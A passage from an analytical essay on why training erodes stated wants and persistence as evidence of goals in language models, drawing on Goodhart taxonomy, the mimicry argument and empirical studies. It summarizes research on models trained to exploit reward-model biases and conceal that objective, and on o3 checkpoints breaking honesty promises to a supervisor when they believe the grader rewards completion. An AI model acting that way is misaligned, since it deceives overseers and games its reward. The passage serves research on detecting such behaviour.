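Finished text written by or with language models has more agency cues than human text in some studies and fewer in others. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found more first-person pronouns and more verbs for internal states in tweets from four language models than in human tweets. But *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that therapists answering mental health questions used the first person more than three language models did, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about half as many pronouns in essays that people wrote with a language model as in essays they wrote alone. A system could therefore be above the human range in one kind of text and below it in another, but these studies compare averages, and a higher average doesn't mean that a system's text lies beyond what people write.

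*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) provides some evidence on combinations too. It tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of text, and none reproduced the human distribution of linguistic features, even when given up to three human examples. The study covers general features of language, so it doesn't show that agency cues occur in unusual combinations.

Researchers could make the comparison for talk of plans fairly soon, because *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analyses nearly 5,000 recordings of people reasoning aloud about an arithmetic puzzle that is also a popular test for language models. The flat part of the curve might resemble a result from *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), which found that models use 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks without becoming more accurate, mainly because they check and explore too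 much. That result is about accuracy, though, and a model that checks its answer ten times might still be more persistent than one that checks it once.

The shape of the discrepancy is harder to establish, because no published study seems to combine an agency cue with an independent measure of goal-directedness. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward scores, which don't directly measure the noise in stated wants. Repetition could plausibly give that noise a heavy tail. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a memoir by a language model that uses "I began to" more than fifty times, but one book isn't enough to establish how common such cases are.

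Measuring a tail would take far more data than checking whether an old regression line still holds for trained systems. To observe even 100 cases in the top 1%, researchers would need 10,000 systems, and Everitt and colleagues tested eight. In the example of talk about plans, the regression line is off by 7 points, while individual scores typically differ from the curve by about 1.3, so testing a handful of systems would expose the error.

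## What happens when training produces the cue without the property?

When training produces a cue directly, without the goals that usually lie behind it, the cue can lose validity even if no system shows an unusual amount of it. This is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, in which an intervention changes the relation between a proxy and a goal.

When a person says she wants to finish a job partly because she does want to finish it, a listener can infer her goal from her words. Suppose instead that training leads a system to say the same thing, and no goal contributes to the words. The system may still have goals, but its words are evidence only of its training.

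Observing a cue is therefore different from setting it. A high thermometer reading is good evidence that a room is warm, unless someone has held a match to the bulb. In the notation of causal inference, P(G | C) is the probability that a system has goals if we observe the cue, and P(G | do(C)) is the probability if someone has set the cue. When the cue has no effect on goals, the second probability equals P(G), the share of systems that have goals whether or not the cue is set.

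An experiment on personality comes close to setting a cue in this way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable. The researchers expected them to give in more to a user's opinion as well, but this tendency hardly changed. The experiment used prompting rather than training, and neither measure concerns goals.

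In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) trained models by rewarding them for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The models came to express these more, and they also became worse at answering questions truthfully. Real training is therefore messier than the second diagram, because it can change other properties, perhaps including goal-directedness, while it sets the cue.

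### Where training can intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene. One is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the proxy itself, like a teacher who changes her students' grades. If she changes only some of them, the grades become less useful but keep some value. Training a system to write "I want to finish this" is an example of metric manipulation.

Someone can also intervene on a step between the goal and the proxy. Perhaps goal-directed systems keep track of unfinished work, which leads them to mention what they have left to do. If a developer gives every chatbot an automatic list of open tasks, all of them may start to mention unfinished work. Their mentions will match the list but will no longer distinguish systems that would pursue those tasks from systems that wouldn't.

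The third possibility is that developers change a shared cause of the cue and the property. Practice on long tasks, for example, might make systems both more goal-directed and more inclined to state wants. If so, stated wants will be a valid cue to goal-directedness across systems with different amounts of practice. If every developer then gives its systems the maximum amount of practice, all the systems may become more goal-directed, but the cue will lose the part of its validity that came from differences in practice.

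Even a developer who knows exactly how a cue relates to goals changes that relation by training a system to produce the cue.

### A worked example

As before, half the systems in a hypothetical population are agents, meaning they are goal-directed, and 80% of the agents and 20% of the non-agents show a cue. This time, training pushes every system towards showing the cue 80% of the time, because raters prefer that rate. The agents already show it at that rate, so only the non-agents change.

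| Non-agents that show the cue | Probability that a system with the cue is an agent | Probability that a system without the cue is an agent | Correlation of cue and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the cue's rate among non-agents rises only from 20% to 21%, the probability that a system with the cue is an agent already falls to 0.79. Early increases lower this probability more than later ones of the same size. A rise from 20% to 30% lowers it by 0.07, whereas a rise from 70% to 80% lowers it by only 0.03.

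This does not require extreme values, because the non-agents only come to resemble systems that observers have seen many times. It also differs from regressional Goodhart, where discarding systems leaves the regression line unchanged. Here the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.33 when half of the non-agents show the cue, and to zero when 80% do.

### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) base an argument about AI consciousness on much the same distinction. They start from mimicry in animals. Predators avoid monarch butterflies because monarchs are toxic, and viceroy butterflies have evolved a similar wing pattern. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic, and the predator is the receiver. The model has an observable feature, S1 (its wing pattern), that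 normally indicates another feature, F (toxicity). The mimic has a similar observable feature, S2. This counts as mimicry because the best explanation of S2 is how receivers react to its resemblance to S1, not the presence of F in the mimic.

A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on fits the same pattern. When people say hello, they usually intend to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting, so the sound is no evidence that the toy intends anything. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

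1. In mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to infer that the mimic has F.
2. Many AI systems are mimics of features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. In those systems, one therefore cannot infer consciousness from such features.

The conclusion is deliberately weak, because a mimic may still have the property. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a zoo. Normally she can conclude from the stripes that it is a zebra. If she knows that the zookeepers care only about appearances and may have painted a mule, she can no longer conclude this from the stripes, though the animal may still be a zebra.

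In the same manuscript, Schwitzgebel says the argument applies most clearly to models like GPT-3, which learned only to match human text. It doesn't apply to AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, because its training rewarded winning rather than looking like a Go player. Current chatbots fall in between, since they learn first from human text, then from approval and sometimes correct answers. He thinks the argument still holds for them because human text still best explains their humanlike output. It would no longer hold for a system shaped mainly by success at real tasks.

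Feedback training can increase mimicry or move a system away from it. If raters reward "I really want to solve this" because it sounds committed, they are the receivers, and their reaction to the sentence explains why it spreads. If the sentence spreads only because it tends to accompany clear explanations, it isn't strictly speaking mimicry, because nobody's reaction to it explains its presence. The second diagram covers both cases, and the observer's inference fails in both, so causal Goodhart is a broader idea than mimicry.

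The appeal to the best explanation also makes the loss look more abrupt than it has to be. In the two-population example, let q be the chance that training alone makes a system show the cue, whatever its goals, and let the old rates of 80% and 20% apply otherwise. An agent is then more likely than a non-agent to show the cue by a factor of

(q + 0.8(1 − q)) / (q + 0.2(1 − q))

The factor is 4 when q is 0, 1.5 when q is 0.5, and 1 when q is 1. At q = 0.5, training accounts for two-thirds of the cue's appearances and is clearly the best explanation for it. Yet a system with the cue has a 0.60 probability of being an agent, so the cue remains weak evidence of agency.

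### From consciousness to goals

The mimicry argument carries over easily to stated wants. Some of Schwitzgebel and Pober's examples are more about goals than consciousness, such as the toy that doesn't intend to greet anyone and a parrot that may or may not want a cracker.

The mimicry argument applies less well to persistence, because mimicry requires a gap between the observable feature and the property it suggests. Schwitzgebel and Pober define complex goal-seeking as a pattern of behaviour and accept that current AI systems may show it. If goal-directedness is behaviour that keeps adjusting to reach an outcome, a system that repeatedly finds new ways to complete an interrupted task is goal-directed, even if it learned this by copying people. There is still some gap when an observer sees only one retry, because one retry is weak evidence of what the system will do next time. A realist,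 for whom a goal is an internal state, would see a gap even if the system persisted for a long time.

One objection is that a cue's origin doesn't determine its validity. Parrots that copy a group's call usually do belong to the group, as Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge, so the call is a valid cue even when it is mimicry. This objection seems right. An observer who learns that training produced an agency cue can no longer assume that the cue is as valid as it is in people, but she can't conclude that it has no validity. It is hard to go further for consciousness because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. They can test for goals by interrupting the task and watching what happens, so in that case the argument is a reason to run the test rather than to suspend judgment.

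Another objection is that children also learn to say "I want" by copying adults. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a child's demand for food is still a direct signal of desire, because the desire explains the demand. *Who Put the I in AI?* considers a similar point about feelings. People learn how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that what they say depends on their internal states. A toddler who says she wants juice will usually stop asking once she has it. A chatbot's stated wants would count as the same kind of evidence only if they varied with what it was pursuing.

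### Does imitation break the link first?

A more serious objection is that a model's stated wants may have no validity even before feedback training. A base model writes "I want to finish this" because people write it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that pretraining selects only for similarity to human text. If the texts had been different, the model would write differently, even if the world were the same. If imitation removes every connection between the sentence and the model's own behaviour, then stated wants have no validity in base models, and feedback training did not cause the loss.

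But imitation copies the relations between sentences as well as the sentences. Suppose that people who write "I want to finish this" in a work log carry on after a setback 80% of the time, and people who don't write it carry on 40% of the time. A base model that imitated such logs perfectly would reproduce both figures, even when its text controlled real software. It would carry on 80% of the time even if someone else had inserted the sentence, because it predicts what comes next from the text so far. Inserting the cue would therefore produce some of the property in this model.

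Later training could break the relation by adding the sentence to both finished and abandoned tasks, so that the model learned the sentence has no bearing on what follows. If the model had originally written the sentence in half of its logs and its overall persistence stayed the same, it would then carry on 60% of the time whether or not the sentence appeared.

Real imitation is much less perfect. Hours of work on a hard problem are much harder to copy than a sentence, and people seldom write down every step. Base models may therefore write about determination much more reliably than they show it. How much of a cue's validity survives imitation is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between cues.

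### Separating imitation from feedback

The best evidence on when self-descriptions enter a model comes from *Who Put the I in AI?*, which asked OLMo 2, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, the same questions about inner life after successive stages of training. In the instruction stage, the model only learns to imitate selected dialogues, so preferences between responses first enter training in the next stage.

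| Stage | Responses in which the model speaks as an AI | Direct questions answered by claiming an inner life |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| After instruction examples | 31.1% | 25.2% |
| After preference training | 33.5% | 12.4% |
| Released model | 33.8% | 8.0% |

Most of the change in the first column happened before preference training. When the base model wrote as an AI, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74% of the time. The paper concludes that this model had learned to depict machines that talk about themselves, and that the instruction examples made such talk its default. Preference training then changed which claims the model made, halving the share that asserted an inner life. These figures come from a small model and cover only claims about consciousness. They measure how often a cue occurs, not how valid it is.

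To measure the cue's validity, researchers would need many base models, plus versions of each after training on instruction examples and after feedback training. They would give every model the same tasks, record the wants stated in its output, and test separately whether it completes the tasks after an interruption. If stated wants barely correlate with persistence in the base models, imitation is enough to explain the weak correlation. If the correlation is substantial before feedback training and drops afterward, feedback training is the more likely cause. The correlation could also rise if later training makes models act on what they write.

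Even a drop in validity at the feedback stage wouldn't show that selection on the cue caused it, because that stage changes many things at once. A useful control would be a second copy of each model, trained with a penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues derived, so that stated wants gain no advantage. If validity fell only in the copies trained without the penalty, selection on the cue would be the best explanation.

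The format of the questions could also distort the comparison. Chatbots normally receive text with markers that show whose turn it is, and base models have not learned to use these markers. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of 206 models, therefore queried base and trained models differently, and acknowledges that its comparisons between them combine the effects of training and format. The effect of format can be large. When *Who Put the I in AI?* removed the markers, the trained versions of OLMo 2 spoke as an AI in only 5 to 7% of responses. Researchers could compare models from each training stage in plain text as well as in their usual format.

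Published work covers only parts of this comparison. Han and colleagues gave six base models and their trained versions questionnaires about personality and self-regulation, which includes goal-directed behaviour. The trained versions rated themselves higher on self-regulation, and their answers varied less when the questions were repeated. The researchers tested behaviour only in trained models, using 12 of them and tasks such as taking risks and resisting a user's opinion. About 24% of the associations between self-ratings and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of these ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest models did somewhat better.

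Without behavioural results for the base models, these figures can't show whether training lowered validity or it was low from the start. The narrower spread of answers may also have weakened the associations, since the researchers analysed repeated runs of each model separately, which left little variation in each analysis.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared different models, which is closer to what an observer needs. The questionnaire covered typical chatbot behaviours, such as refusing too readily, and 151 people rated samples of the models' actual behaviour. The correlation between self-reports and these ratings averaged only 0.09, although it reached 0.40 for verbosity. The study did not measure goal pursuit, and a correlation at a single point in time cannot separate the effects of imitation from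 those of feedback.

Researchers could also test whether a model's goals still affect what it says about them. *Who Put the I in AI?* proposes changing an internal state while keeping the prompt fixed and checking whether the model's report changes too. Researchers would have to identify the state independently of the report, since otherwise they might only be changing the model's disposition to write that kind of sentence. In a grid task like the one Arghal and colleagues used, they could try to change the model's internal representation of where its goal is, then check whether both its moves and its stated destination change. If only the stated destination changed, they would have reason to doubt that it shares a cause with the moves.

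### When the property is the easiest way to produce the cue

Training can also produce a cue by producing the property. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), Eddy Nahmias suggests that the best or only way to mimic some properties may be to reproduce them. A butterfly that evolved to mimic the monarch's poison, rather than its appearance, would be poisonous. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly note that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one.

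How easily a system can produce a cue without the property depends on what the receiver checks. A system can state a want in a few words, and a rater who reads only those words can't tell whether the system has that want. Sustained success on long tasks is much harder to imitate. To complete a job of several hundred steps despite failed tools, missing files and changed instructions, a system probably needs more than a fixed routine of retrying. It has to notice when it is off course and adjust, and doing so reliably is most of what goal-directedness means. Training that rewards completed tasks, like the outcome-based training Lambert describes, could therefore make systems both more persistent and more goal-directed, provided they can't pass the test by exploiting its flaws.

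Suppose that 40 of 50 agents and 10 of 50 non-agents persist at long tasks. The validity of persistence as a cue, measured as the probability that a persistent system is an agent, is then 0.80. Training makes another 20 of the non-agents persist. If they do so without acquiring goals, only 40 of the 70 persistent systems are agents, and the probability falls to 0.57. If all 20 persist because they have become goal-directed, it rises to 0.86. If 16 of the 20 have become agents, it stays at 0.80. The probability holds steady when the systems that newly show the cue have the property as often as those that showed it before.

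The correlation, however, falls slightly when all 20 become agents, from 0.60 to 0.52, because the 10 agents that don't persist now make up a third of the systems without the cue. But demanding tasks may also expose systems that had only seemed persistent. If 8 of the 10 original false cases stop showing the cue, the correlation rises to 0.75. Training can then raise validity, mainly by making the cue harder to produce without the property.

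A single system may contain cues of both kinds. Outcome-based training could make a model's persistence a better guide to its goals, while the sentences it writes about wanting to finish still come from human text and raters' preferences. An observer could then have good reason to treat the model's behaviour after a setback as evidence of its goals, but very little reason to trust its account of why it carried on. It is therefore better to ask Schwitzgebel's question, whether a system is still a mimic, about each cue separately.

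## When is the loss of validity adversarial?

Training can make a cue an unreliable sign of the goal it usually indicates, even when nobody wants to mislead the observer. But some people benefit when the observer misjudges a system's goals. A company that sells chatbot companions may earn more if customers believe the chatbot wants to talk to them, and a company facing a safety review may prefer a system that seems to want nothing. These are cases of adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent whose goals differ from the observer's exploits the proxy, here the cue.

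Manheim and Garrabrant divide such cases into two groups. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts on its own initiative, knowing which metric someone else will use. In a cobra effect, the person who uses the metric also offers a reward for it, and the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras because the British paid for dead ones.

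Their simple model of misalignment has two metrics:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A·X

Suppose reviewers approve systems that look harmless. Apparent harmlessness (M_R) is actual harmlessness (G_R) plus polish (X), which averages zero. The company cares about profit (G_A), measured relative to its average, and favours versions for which profit times polish is high. This rule alone favours profitable, polished versions and unprofitable, unpolished ones equally. The reviewers then reject most of the unpolished versions, so the ones that remain are mostly profitable. Their selection has served the company's goal, although neither polish nor profit is related to harmlessness.

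### Who is the adversary?

The adversary could be the developer or the trained system. Developers clearly have goals, but a system can be an adversary only if it has goals too, which is what the observer is trying to find out. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged the models in their experiments too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

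*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while the other categories refer to statistics. It still accepts the mixed definitions, because no single formalism seems to fit Goodhart's law, and it proposes subdividing the adversarial category rather than dropping it. One subdivision is corrupted information, as when executives whose bonuses depend on earnings inflate the figures they report.

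In a reply, Manheim points to his own attempt at a subdivision in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He distinguishes five kinds of failure, which range from agents accidentally steering one another to one agent feeding another false inputs or hijacking its goals. He also says that every failure involving several agents could happen to a single agent, but that with several agents the cause is misaligned goals or poor coordination.

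A company that releases only the versions of its system with the most appealing stated wants causes a regressional loss, and one that trains its system to state wants causes a causal loss. Knowing that there is an adversary helps the observer predict what will happen if she switches to another cue, though it doesn't tell her how much validity the old cue has lost. Noise in the old cue won't carry over to the new one, but a company that profits from her verdict will start optimizing the new cue too.

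### What higher stakes do to a cue

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this kind of contest. Agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if they didn't care what others inferred, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. Observers see only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, the final action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

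For competing developers, the natural action could be how often a company's system would state wants if the company ignored appearances. Gaming ability could be how cheaply the company can add more. Here is a simple invented example. Natural rates, η, have a standard deviation of 1. Gaming abilities, γ, average 5, also have a standard deviation of 1, and are independent of natural rates. A company earns s for each unit by which it raises observers' estimate of its natural rate, and pays (a − η)²/(2γ) to show a rate of a instead. If observers raise their estimate by b for each extra unit of the cue, the company's best choice is

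a = η + s·b·γ

Observers who understand this use the regression slope b of natural rates on observed rates, which satisfies b = 1/(1 + s²b²). Solving for b gives the values in the table.

| Stakes, s | Observers' weight, b | Correlation of cue with natural rate | Correlation of cue with gaming ability | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5 |
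| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 15 |

These observers subtract the average exaggeration, so the companies don't fool them on average, but the observers become less able to tell companies apart. The loss for agency cues is greater than the table shows, because even the natural rate is only a cue to goal-directedness. If the natural rate correlates 0.6 with goal-directedness, and gaming ability is unrelated to goal-directedness, the validity of stated wants is 0.42 at stakes of 2 and 0.27 at stakes of 10.

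Frankel and Kartik also find that when more observers can see agents' actions, those actions can become less informative to the existing observers. Safety researchers might learn something from a chatbot's stated wants while few other people pay attention to them. If customers then begin to choose chatbots by the same cue, companies have more reason to adjust it, and the researchers learn less.

A company that wants its system to look harmless would push the cue down instead of up. If every company did so, the correlations with natural rates would be the same as in the table. But if half push up and half push down, and an observer who still uses a straight line can't tell which is which, the correlation at stakes of 2 is 0.44 instead of 0.71, because she can no longer subtract the average exaggeration. Knowing how a company makes its money would help her considerably by suggesting which way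 it pushes.

In this model, scepticism limits gaming because companies gain less from faking a cue when observers discount it. That limit is absent when raters simply enjoy hearing that a chatbot wants to help. If companies earned s for each unit of the cue, regardless of what anyone inferred from it, the cue's correlation with natural rates would be 0.45 at stakes of 2 and 0.10 at stakes of 10. Feedback training may be closer to this case, because raters reward responses they like and observers' doubts don't affect the score.

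Where inferences do matter, observers can reduce gaming by promising to rely on the cue less than the evidence warrants. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) recommends such a commitment. In the example at stakes of 2, lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.42 raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.77 and lowers the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46. The promise has to be binding, because once companies have responded to it, the most accurate weight is 0.59. A regulator might be able to make such a promise, but a single user can't, because no company will change its system for one person.

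### Gaming without an intention to deceive

A cue can stop being informative without anyone intending it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make this point about sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay for the magazine Aeon, also published by YFile (2023), a York University news site. They describe a "gaming problem", in which a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient.

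Andrews and Birch's main example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. In people, such reports are evidence of feelings. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so Andrews and Birch argue that its words were no longer evidence of feelings. The problem would remain even if a chatbot interrupted a request for advertising copy to plead for recognition. Andrews and Birch wrote such a plea in their article and pointed out that the article would soon be in the training data.

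A system could also have an objective that it achieves better by appearing sentient. Andrews and Birch imagine one that maximizes user satisfaction and learns that users are more satisfied when they believe their chatbot is a sentient companion. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts this with animal research, where someone studying a mouse doesn't have to worry that it knows what people find persuasive and has decided to persuade them.

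Another of their examples is a robot built at Imperial College London for training doctors. It displays a pained expression when it registers pressure, and Andrews and Birch say that this programming destroys the expression's value as a marker of sentience. The expression may still be an excellent cue to how hard the doctor is pressing. Similarly, gaming can make a stated want useless as evidence of feeling but leave it some value as evidence of goal-directedness, so their conclusion about sentience does not settle whether stated wants are evidence of goals.

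They also hold that a marker loses its evidential value as soon as it can be gamed. This seems too strong, for the same reason that the mimicry argument doesn't show that a cue is worthless. A cue remains informative if only a few of the systems that could game it do so.

### Adversarial or causal?

Unintended gaming is arguably adversarial. Developers who train on user satisfaction have a goal other than helping observers judge correctly, and they are responsible for the training. The resulting behaviour also fits its audience unusually well, since random noise would be unlikely to produce the descriptions of fear that people find most convincing.

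The case for calling the loss of validity causal is stronger. A developer who trains on satisfaction may never have thought about observers, and a system that imitates need not have any goal. Training sets the cue by a route that doesn't pass through the property, which is how causal Goodhart works. Manheim and Garrabrant classify even the ordinary cobra effect, which involves an agent, as a form of causal Goodhart in which the agent manipulates the metric. "Causal" describes how the link between cue and property breaks. "Adversarial" adds that an agent with other goals broke it by exploiting the metric, so the term applies only when there is such an agent.

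One way to check for an adversary is to change the observers' criteria but not the raters'. Suppose safety researchers announce that they will ignore chatbots' stated wants and instead test how chatbots respond to interruptions. Ordinary feedback training would continue unchanged, since the raters' preferences are the same, but a developer set on passing the review would start training on interruptions. The check is imperfect because the announcement would end up in training data, and later models might imitate what it describes without anyone intending it.

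### Right that there is a goal, wrong about which

Treating the trained system as the adversary raises a puzzle specific to agency cues. Suppose a system writes "I want to finish this" because it has worked out that raters approve of such sentences, and would write something else if they approved of something else. An observer concludes that the system has the goal of finishing the task. She is right that it has a goal and wrong only about which one, because the system is pursuing approval.

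A system can pretend to be in pain without feeling anything, but it can't strategically pretend to have goals without having at least one. If it has no goals, it isn't an adversary, and its words are a habit that training produced. Treating the system as the adversary therefore can't support the conclusion that the cue indicates no agency. To reach that conclusion, one has to attribute the loss of validity to causal Goodhart or to a developer whose goals shaped the words.

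The cue can become more valid as evidence that a system has a goal while becoming less valid as evidence of what that goal is. In a hypothetical population of 100 systems, 30 pursue the tasks they are given and 70 have no goals. Of the 30, 24 write the sentence, as do 14 of the 70. Training then turns 30 of the systems without goals into approval-seekers. Of these, 27 write the sentence, as do 8 of the 40 that still have no goals.

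| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A system with the cue has some goal | 63% | 86% |
| A system with the cue has the stated goal | 63% | 41% |
| Correlation of cue with having some goal | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of cue with having the stated goal | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The cue can still lose its validity for the existence of a goal. If training also gave the habit to 36 of the 40 systems without goals, the correlation with having some goal would be about −0.07. The observer would still be right about every approval-seeker, but the sentence wouldn't help her distinguish approval-seekers from systems that have only the habit. This part of the cue's validity would be lost because of the systems without goals, not the adversaries.

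An adversarial system might also hide its goals. If raters penalize systems for saying they want things, a system that pursues approval has a reason to say that it wants nothing. An observer who believes this claim will wrongly conclude that the system has no goal.

Behaviour that adjusts to keep winning approval is goal-directed in the sense used here, whether or not anyone would find the goal appealing. One could fairly object that this is too thin to be the agency people have in mind, since a lonely user who thinks her chatbot wants her company has inferred much more than a tendency to adjust its output to a score. But that objection concerns what she believes about the goal, not whether the behaviour is goal-directed.

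### Do models act on beliefs about what earns reward?

The puzzle matters in practice only if some systems pursue approval rather than just repeat what earned it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue approval. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalize advice to see a doctor. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and kept the other five out of this training.

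The model also came to exploit the five untrained errors more often. In another test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model bias, such as one toward code blocks. They asked about a different article and checked whether the answer catered to the bias. To rule out general suggestibility, they compared this with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the reward training, the model catered to reward models barely more than to the other groups, and the difference grew throughout that training. Models that were not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.

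Learned habits alone would not explain why the model adopted the new preferences. Marks and colleagues therefore conclude that it had acquired an objective, meaning that its behavior is consistent with pursuing something across many settings, including unfamiliar ones. That is close to an interpretivist's criterion for a goal.

They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover it without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three had access to the training data and succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. When that team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. This was a fair hint, but the team couldn't tell whether the odd behaviour served an objective or was just what training had reinforced. Because the researchers deliberately created the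 objective, the experiment shows that a model can have one, but not that ordinary feedback training produces it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence from less contrived training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards a behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then measure how much more often the behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader rewards it.

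The documents describe a second authority because, when they described only one, models assumed that others agreed with it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law preferred a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must prefer it too.

They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could complete the job only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

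| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it saw any documents.

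A promise is the closest thing in these experiments to a stated want, because in it the system says what it will try to do. When the late checkpoint believed that honesty was rewarded, it kept 91% of its promises, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it aimed to be honest. If it came to believe that completion was rewarded, it would keep only 13%, so the observer would have been wrong about which goal it had.

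The trend was similar for neutral coding-style choices. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities rose during training, while comparisons without the grader changed relatively little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results concern particular coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn against assuming that a model seeks reward everywhere. The o3 run also isn't an example of training on raters' approval, and a released model would normally have gone through safety training. The method also can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. An observer who correctly identifies that a model is pursuing reward may therefore still be wrong about its ultimate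 goal.

Neither study measured how often models say what they want, but researchers could use the same method to do so. They could tell one copy of a model that raters like it to say what it wants and users don't, tell another copy the reverse, and count how often each does it. They could then interrupt both copies partway through a task. If the copies differed in how often they said they wanted to finish but not in how often they finished, the model would be using the words to win approval, and something else would explain its persistence.

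## Does validity fall evenly or only at the extremes of optimization?

An observer seldom knows which of the four mechanisms is affecting a cue, but she may still want to know whether she can trust the cue in a lightly trained system, or in one that states wants only moderately often. "Evenly" can mean three things. Validity could fall evenly across the values of one cue, so that systems that state few wants become as hard to read as systems that state many. It could fall evenly as optimization pressure rises, instead of staying high and then dropping sharply. Or it could fall evenly across cues, so that stated wants, self-reflection and persistence all become less informative together.

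| Mechanism | Across values of one cue | As pressure rises | Across cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The regression line holds at every value | The correlation falls gradually | Falls most for cues that selection acts on most directly |
| Extremal | Ordinary values keep their meaning, unfamiliar ones lose it | Little loss until many systems leave the familiar range | Falls most for cues that training moves furthest |
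| Causal | All values lose meaning | Loss starts with the first change | Falls most for cues that are easy to produce without goals |
| Adversarial | Even if verdicts rise steadily with the cue, otherwise worst near a pass mark | Loss grows with the stakes and can jump when the adversary learns what observers check | Falls most for cues that observers weigh most |

The last cell follows from the model of competing companies, in which a company exaggerates a cue in proportion to the weight observers give it. At stakes of 2, a cue with a weight of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 with the companies' natural rates. A second cue with a weight of only 0.1 that cost the same to exaggerate would still have a correlation of 0.98.

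These patterns are easy to confuse because a sharp boundary for individual systems can produce a gradual loss across a population. In the earlier planning example, scores stop rising at five mentions of plans per thousand words. Suppose systems start out like people, averaging three mentions, and training adds the same number of mentions to each. At the start, the observer's old line overestimates planning scores by an average of 0.01 points. This average error grows gradually, to 0.08 when the average system makes four mentions, 0.40 at five and 1.08 at six, even though the relation changes abruptly at five for each system.

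An observer who watches only the correlation can also mistake causal failure for a late failure. In the earlier example where training favours stated wants by 0.5, strong pressure lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.43. At the much lighter pressure of β = 1, the correlation has only fallen to 0.58, but the chance that a system with the cue is goal-directed has already dropped from 80% to 75%.

### How reward changes with pressure

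Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement of how a proxy fails as optimization pressure increases. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

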